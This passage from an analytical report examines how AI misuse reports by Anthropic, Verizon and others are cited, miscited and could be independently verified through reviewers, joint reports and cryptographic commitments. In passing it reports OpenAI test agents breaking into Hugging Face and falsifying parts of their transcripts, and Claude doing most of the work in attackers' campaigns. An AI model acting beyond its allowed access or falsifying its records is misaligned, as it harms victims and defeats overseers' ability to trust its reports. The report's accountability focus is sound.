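| Number | 793 actors | 832 accounts |
| Median number of techniques | 15 | 16 |
| Who detected the misuse | Anthropic | Anthropic |

If Anthropic kept all 793 attackers in the longer study, they make up about 95 per cent of its 832. Adding the two figures would give 1,625 attackers, about twice as many as either study contains. The difference between the medians doesn't show that attackers are using AI for more things, because Guru and colleagues found a median of 16 in both halves of the year they studied.

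The number of people behind these figures is also uncertain. Guru and colleagues use "actors" and "accounts" for the same 832 cases, but one person can open several accounts, and an account whose key was stolen can contain the work of two people.

Some descriptions of the Verizon report make the two studies look more independent than they are. theCUBE Research wrote that Verizon had "observed" attackers using AI to choose targets, get into systems and write malware. Security Point Break called the work Verizon's analysis of Anthropic's data, while TechTarget credited researchers from both companies. Anthropic says in a footnote that it provided the analysis. If it gave Verizon only finished classifications, Verizon could check whether the totals added up but not whether a particular account had produced malware.

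TechTarget also left out the word "median" and wrote that attackers used AI across 15 techniques, which sounds like the total for all attackers. The total in Anthropic's longer study was 482.

The espionage campaign may appear twice in Verizon's report. Anthropic gave the group the maximum score in its account study and compared it with the other accounts in the study, so the data Verizon received probably included the group. According to the National Law Review, Verizon also cites reports that Anthropic published in November 2025. A reader could think the account data and the cited report corroborate each other, although both would describe the same group from the same records.

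A report that combines different kinds of data can also be misread. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* states in its headline that AI helped hackers exploit vulnerabilities in 31 per cent of recent breaches. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* gives 31 per cent as the share of breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability, whether or not the attacker used AI. That figure comes from Verizon's collection of breaches, while Verizon's section on AI covers accounts that Anthropic closed. Neither dataset can show how many of those breaches involved AI.

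Verizon's section is still useful because it compares Anthropic's data with what is known about malware in general. According to theCUBE Research, most of the malware work in Anthropic's data involved well-known techniques with plenty of examples already public. Fewer than 2.5 per cent of the observations involved rarer techniques with few earlier examples. This comparison helps to show whether the model was giving attackers something they would have struggled to find elsewhere, which a count of accounts can't show.

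### The extortion case and the intelligence director

In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, seems to have cited an Anthropic case when she presented the annual assessment of threats to the United States to the Senate's intelligence committee. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, gave one example of how AI was changing hacking, saying that in August 2025 "cyber actors used an AI tool" for data extortion against government, health care and emergency services organisations and religious institutions. She did not name the tool, the attackers or her source.

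This is very probably GTG-2002, the extortion case in Anthropic's August 2025 report. Anthropic listed victims in government, healthcare, emergency services and religious institutions, and Gabbard named the same four groups in the same order. She added only "public health", which probably comes from the US government's name for a critical infrastructure sector, Healthcare and Public Health. Anthropic had already described the targets as international.

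Gabbard's August date is another clue, because it fits the publication of Anthropic's report better than the attacks themselves. Anthropic published the report in late August and dated the attacks only to "the last month", so at least some of them may have taken place in July.

The intelligence agencies may have had their own evidence, since Anthropic had shared technical indicators with the authorities. But Gabbard's example adds nothing to what Anthropic had already published about the attack, so it can't count as a second observation.

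Her example appears in three official documents, as three versions of one sentence. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), a press release from her office, contains her prepared remarks. The next day she gave the same example to the House intelligence committee, as recorded in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (Gabbard, 2026).

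The written threat assessment that Gabbard was presenting describes no AI-assisted extortion, though it says that AI has the potential to influence offensive and defensive cyber operations (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). It is therefore a mistake to cite the assessment as confirming the extortion case. The difference between her statement and the assessment matters because all the intelligence agencies contributed to the assessment. Gabbard told the senators that her statement conveyed the agencies' views and not her own, but she mentioned the extortion case only as an example and did not say who had established it.

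### Where "China-run" came from

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) covered the Senate hearing and attributed a statement about a "China-run" extortion operation to Gabbard. The phrase "China-run" is the article's own wording and appears outside its quotation marks. Neither her prepared remarks nor her opening statements to the two committees connect the operation with China.

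Anthropic's report describes a "cybercriminal" and names no country. One of its simulated files shows the attacker asking the model to communicate in Russian. That is weak evidence of nationality, because people in many countries speak Russian and Anthropic reconstructed the file for illustration, but it doesn't point to China.

As far as these documents show, Defense One introduced the attribution. The reporter may have heard something later in the hearing, but the article doesn't cite it. A mix-up seems more likely, because Anthropic's August report includes a separate case about a Chinese attacker, and the company's best-known case, the espionage campaign, also involved a suspected Chinese group.

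Other details also changed between accounts. Anthropic's full report said that the operation had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations. Its announcement said that the attacker had "targeted" at least 17, and The Japan Times (2025) wrote that the scheme had "impacted" that many. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, wrote of several operations where Gabbard had described one, though it did not link the extortion to China.

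| Account | Attacker | Victims | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full report | A cybercriminal | At least 17 organisations potentially affected | None |
| Anthropic, announcement | A cybercriminal | At least 17 organisations targeted | None |
| The Japan Times | A hacker | At least 17 organisations impacted | None |
| Gabbard | Cyber actors | Four groups of organisations, no number | None |
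| Defense One | Unnamed perpetrators | The same groups, no number | China |
| ExecutiveGov | Cyber actors | The same groups, in several operations | None |

A later writer who relied on the Defense One version could report that "the US intelligence director has confirmed that China used AI for extortion." That would be a serious accusation against a government, and it would appear to have an excellent source. Reading the official transcript is enough to prevent this mistake.

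### PromptLock and the MIT Sloan paper

Sometimes a claim leads back to real evidence that somebody has misunderstood. In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program used a freely downloadable OpenAI model to write scripts that could search, copy and encrypt a computer's files. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for analysis. The company had not seen PromptLock used in an attack and thought it was probably a proof of concept, but the news spread as a story about criminals.

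Researchers at New York University then recognised the program as their own. They had built it for an academic study, *Ransomware 3.0*, and uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. ESET updated its account in early September.

ESET was right about what the program did. Other security companies could have downloaded the same file and found the same prompts inside, and their agreement would have been good evidence about the code, but they would have had no evidence of a crime. For LAMEHUG, the malware that used a model to generate commands, Ukraine's national CERT had both the code and the emails attackers had used to send it to officials.

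In 2025 researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and a company called Safe Security published a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*. They examined more than 2,800 ransomware incidents and attributed about 80 per cent of those in 2024 to attackers who used AI. The original evidence for that figure was too weak to support it.

Kevin Beaumont, the security researcher who also criticised Anthropic's espionage report, objected that the paper, without evidence, treated almost every major ransomware gang as an AI user. The paper also listed Emotet, an old malware operation, as an example of an AI-driven threat. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper from its website after the criticism.

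Anyone who traced the 80 per cent figure to its source would have found a famous university, and might not have asked how the researchers knew that a particular gang had used AI in a particular attack. Even with good evidence about the gangs, the figure would have had the same weakness as CrowdStrike's 89 per cent, because a gang that uses AI doesn't necessarily use it in every attack. Articles and presentations that quoted the figure before the withdrawal may stay online, where readers have no way to tell that the original is gone.

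### Commercial ties

Two companies with a close business relationship can still base their reports on separate evidence, but the relationship can affect what each looks for and how willing it is to disagree with the other in public.

Google owns Mandiant, and most of the general claims about AI in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* came from Google's threat researchers. A reader who cites both that report and Google's AI tracker may therefore be citing the same analysts twice. Mandiant's investigations inside victims' systems don't have this problem, because they draw on logs that exist regardless of who owns Mandiant.

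Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, so it would prefer customers not to associate AI with crime. But it also investigates intrusions and sells security products, and that business benefits if customers worry about AI-assisted attacks. Because it is hard to predict which way these incentives would bias a report, it is better to judge the report by the evidence it gives. In the hotel Wi-Fi case, Microsoft's server addresses and malware analysis deserve more weight than its unexplained statement about AI.

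Verizon takes part in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Verizon has reason to value that access, and a company in its position might hesitate to publish something that embarrassed Anthropic. Nothing suggests that Verizon changed or suppressed a finding. Its finding that attackers mostly used AI for familiar techniques makes AI-written malware sound less frightening. That finding also suits Anthropic, because it suggests that Claude mainly helped attackers with things they could have learned elsewhere.

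Readers can check whether the partner disclosed these ties, chose which data to examine, and could have published a result the AI company disliked, but they can't measure the ties' effect.

### What a competent partner can check

Anthropic and Verizon could reasonably reply that sharing data with an experienced partner is better than not sharing it. Verizon's researchers have studied breaches for many years, so they might notice an impossible total, a badly defined category or a claim that conflicts with what they see in real attacks, and they could refuse to publish it. A newspaper that rewrites an announcement is unlikely to do any of this.

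The odds calculation can include such a check. Suppose that the AI company's own report has already raised the odds to 4 to 1. A partner that sees only summaries would endorse the claim 90 per cent of the time if it was true and 60 per cent of the time if it was false. Its endorsement multiplies the odds by 1.5:

4 × (0.90 / 0.60) = 6 to 1, or a chance of about 86%

Now suppose that the partner can choose accounts at random and read the conversations, so that it would endorse a false claim only 15 per cent of the time:

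4 × (0.90 / 0.15) = 24 to 1, or a chance of 96%

With these invented numbers, a partner with good access raises the odds more than another independent source of the original quality, which would have raised them only to 16 to 1. So a well-informed auditor who works from the company's own records can be more useful than an outsider with separate but poor evidence.

How much Verizon's involvement adds therefore depends on what it received. Anthropic's footnote mentions an analysis, which sounds closer to the summaries than to the conversations. Verizon may have asked for more and tested some of the classifications, but its name on the report doesn't show that it did.

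A partner that read every conversation could confirm that the 832 accounts are in the right categories and still learn nothing about the attackers Anthropic never caught.

Verizon could supply a second observation from its own collection of breaches. If investigators had recovered malware from one of those breaches before Anthropic shared anything, and it matched malware that a banned user had written with Claude, the match would link two independently collected sets of evidence.

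## Ways to let outsiders check the evidence

An AI company can have good reasons not to publish an attacker's conversations or a victim's name. Outsiders could still check much of a misuse report if the company showed the evidence to a third party or prepared it for outsiders to check later. The table compares six ways of doing this.

| Arrangement | Claims it can test | Main cost | Who chooses the evidence |
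|---|---|---|---|
| An independent reviewer reads selected logs | AI use and the AI's share; partly the other four | Expert time, and one more party holding sensitive data | The provider, unless the reviewer can ask for more |
| The provider and an incident-response firm write a joint report | Intrusion, infrastructure, AI use, the AI's share | Legal work and the victim's permission | Each company, from its own records |
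| A government advisory states its own basis | Intrusion, infrastructure, actor | The risk of exposing a source | The agency |
| A victim agrees to be named | Intrusion, infrastructure | Possible lawsuits and lost customers | The victim |
| The provider publishes more after an investigation | Infrastructure, actor, the AI's share | Staff time and longer storage | The provider |
| The provider makes a cryptographic commitment | None by itself | Almost nothing | The provider |

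Uplift would remain a matter of judgement, even for a reviewer who had read the prompts.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The best precedent for letting outsiders read an AI company's records is an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI's own agents, not a customer, caused the break-in during a test, so the investigators had no outside attacker to identify and no customer's conversations to protect.

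METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, instead of the planned two. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

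OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A search like this tends to miss anything that doesn't already look like an attack. After the investigators noted gaps, OpenAI searched more broadly and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. From this, they estimated that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity, although many transcripts had small parts missing.

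METR stated several other limits:

- OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added by OpenAI, and the extent of the security breach was out of scope.
- There was far too much text for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes.
- The agents under investigation had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts.
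- OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR wrote that, apart from the cases it noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.
- METR did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and acknowledged that this had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. It stood by its findings.

### A reviewer for a misuse report

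A reviewer with similar access could test Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic and the reviewer would first have to agree on what counts as a step. The reviewer could then pick 400 steps at random, read the conversation around each one, and record whether a person, Claude or a fixed rule had chosen it. If Claude had chosen 340 of them, the estimate would be 85 per cent, with a margin of error of:

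1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

The real margin of error would be wider because steps from the same session tend to resemble each other. The result would also cover only the work that Anthropic could see.

METR's check for missing transcripts would work better with a victim's help. The reviewer could pick 100 of the attacker's commands at random from the victim's logs and look for each in the provider's records. Missing commands would suggest that the attacker did some of the work outside the provider's service or that the provider left relevant records out of its selection. The provider could not prepare for this test because it would not know which commands the reviewer had picked.

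Reviewers can sometimes check the evidence without reading the conversations. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a pilot in which Anthropic let METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford each study about 250,000 conversations without seeing the raw transcripts. A reviewer could use such a system to find out how often attackers approved a step themselves. But a reviewer who sees only totals can't tell whether the system mistook a failed break-in for a successful one. The pilot also left out customers who use Claude through its API, as the French-speaking hacktivist with the stolen keys did.

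A review could fail if the provider picks a friendly reviewer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued that reviewers working inside an AI company should have no other significant business with it. Anthropic's first choice for that role was Accenture, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group.

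An independent reviewer may not control what it publishes. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over outside evaluators. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports.

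Redactions can leave the public having to trust the reviewer instead of the company. After METR assessed how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In his post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he explained that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. In a misuse case, the reviewer should at least be able to list the records it asked for and didn't get.

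### Joint reports, advisories and named victims

An incident-response firm has the evidence that an AI provider most needs, but that evidence usually belongs to the victim that hired the firm. The victim would have to agree to share it, and its lawyers might refuse while a lawsuit was possible. Anthropic or OpenAI might also hesitate to open its records to Mandiant because Mandiant's owner, Google, is a competitor.

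A joint report would need to state which company established each finding, from which records and on what date. Microsoft left this unclear in the hotel Wi-Fi case. Two companies working together may also settle on one version of events too early. To reduce this risk, each could write a timeline before seeing the other's, and they could then publish any differences that remain.

A government agency could mark each finding in an advisory as coming from victims' logs, its own intelligence or a company. This would cost little, but an attacker might infer from even the word "intelligence" that they were being monitored, so agencies would probably use the vaguest label that was still accurate.

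Victims can confirm an intrusion without being publicly named. For example, a provider could ask each victim to tell a reviewer whether it found the attacker in its logs. The reviewer would then publish only how many victims the provider had notified, how many replied, and how many found the attacker. If a provider reported 14 break-ins and nine victims confirmed theirs, readers would have evidence for those nine that didn't come from the provider. Confirmation from a named victim is better still, because other people can question the victim.

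Victims who agree to speak may not be typical. A company that stopped the attacker early has more reason to speak than one that lost its customers' medical records. Some victims may also be the provider's customers and reluctant to contradict it.

### Publishing more after an investigation

A provider that withholds evidence because of a police investigation could state in its report when it will reconsider the decision. Without a date, the provider could easily forget the case, and many investigations never formally end. If it later releases the evidence, it could include the dates when the attacker used each server, how it calculated any percentages, and the number of victims who confirmed a break-in.

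Records may be deleted before outsiders can check them. Under Anthropic's two-year limit, flagged conversations from the 2025 espionage campaign could be deleted by September 2027 unless the company makes an exception. A short early account would help. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of an AI agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

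The provider would still choose what to release and might publish only evidence that supported its original report. An incident-response firm or reviewer who had seen the rest could object.

### Sealing the evidence in advance

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. Before publishing its report, the provider puts its evidence in a file, adds a long random number and calculates a hash of the two together:

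published hash = hash(random number + evidence file)

The provider prints the hash in the report and keeps the file and the random number private. If it later gives both to a court or a reviewer, they can repeat the calculation. There is no known practical way to alter the file without changing the hash.

The random number stops people from guessing the contents. There are only about 4.3 billion ordinary internet addresses, so if the file contained only one address, somebody could hash every possible address on a home computer and find the match.

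A provider can also seal many records at once and open them one at a time. It hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one hash is left. It publishes only this final hash of the structure, which is called a Merkle tree. To show that one record out of about a million was in the set, the provider needs to reveal that record, its random number and 20 other hashes, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A hospital could therefore check that the provider had sealed the records of the break-in at the hospital, without seeing anything about the other victims.

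A commitment shows that a record has not changed since the provider published the hash, but not that the record was complete or true. The provider could have left out every conversation in which the model failed, or committed to a transcript in which the model falsely claimed to have stolen a password. It could also commit to several versions and later reveal the most convenient one, so the hash should be in the report itself. If the provider deletes the file or loses the random number, nobody can check the record against the hash.

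Commitments are more useful when combined with the other arrangements. A provider and an incident-response firm could each publish a hash of their timeline before comparing the two, so that neither could change its own afterwards without being detected. A reviewer could also pick records at random from a sealed set. If 5 per cent of the records contradicted the report, a sample of 60 would have only about a 4.6 per cent chance of including none of them (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

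### Privacy and secrecy

Privacy advocates could reasonably object to giving outsiders any access to conversations. Classifiers make mistakes, so flagged conversations may include those of security researchers or novelists. Patients whose stolen records appear in an attacker's conversation never agreed to let a reviewer read them. If providers kept conversations longer to allow checks, everyone's data would be at risk for longer.

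Attackers can also target reviewers. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels and restricts who may see it, but it disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public AI models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes that they got no sensitive information. The evidence behind a misuse report would be safer if reviewers worked on the provider's premises and took away only their notes.

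Some customers are willing to have their conversations reviewed, but not by the provider's staff. Many have rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). Metz writes in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers who store their own logs under Anthropic's new system also hold the encryption keys, so a reviewer at Anthropic would have to ask them for access.

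Providers also object that nobody requires them to publish misuse reports. They might publish fewer if each report led to weeks of outside review. A provider could limit the burden by offering a review only for its most important claims, such as an attribution to a government or a statement that AI did nearly all of the work.

### Whether existing commitments and laws apply

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Both companies also signed a White House accord that includes outside auditors. So far, none of these commitments seems to cover misuse reports.

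Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun this work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that six METR employees have access to internal systems but not to customer data. Hackers who use Claude through an account are customers, so the six presumably can't see their conversations. The publication terms would still suit a misuse review quite well, because Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and METR can publicly challenge redactions.

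OpenAI's agreements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, to study alignment and safeguards in models during training and internal use. The blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that they fell well short of Altman's pledge. One of Apollo's terms would be worth copying. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

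METR's list of publications up to November 2026 contains no review of a customer-misuse report. Such a review would need different skills, because the reviewer would have to read intrusion logs as well as model transcripts. There may also be too few people to do it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Reviewing one misuse case is a much smaller job, but METR needed three people and a lot of computing for a single incident.

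The Decoder lists three state transparency bills that Anthropic backed, in California, New York and Illinois. None appears to require an outsider to check a misuse report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for mandatory outside testing in four areas, including cybersecurity. Those tests would show what a model could do for an attacker, but they wouldn't check a company's report of how a particular attacker had used it.

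Some of the evidence already goes to threat-sharing bodies, through which banks, hospitals or energy companies warn each other about attacks. These bodies exist to pass on warnings quickly, and their confidentiality rules often prevent members from publishing what they find. But a body with several hundred members could ask them whether they had found a provider's indicators in their logs on the listed dates, and publish the number that had without naming anyone.
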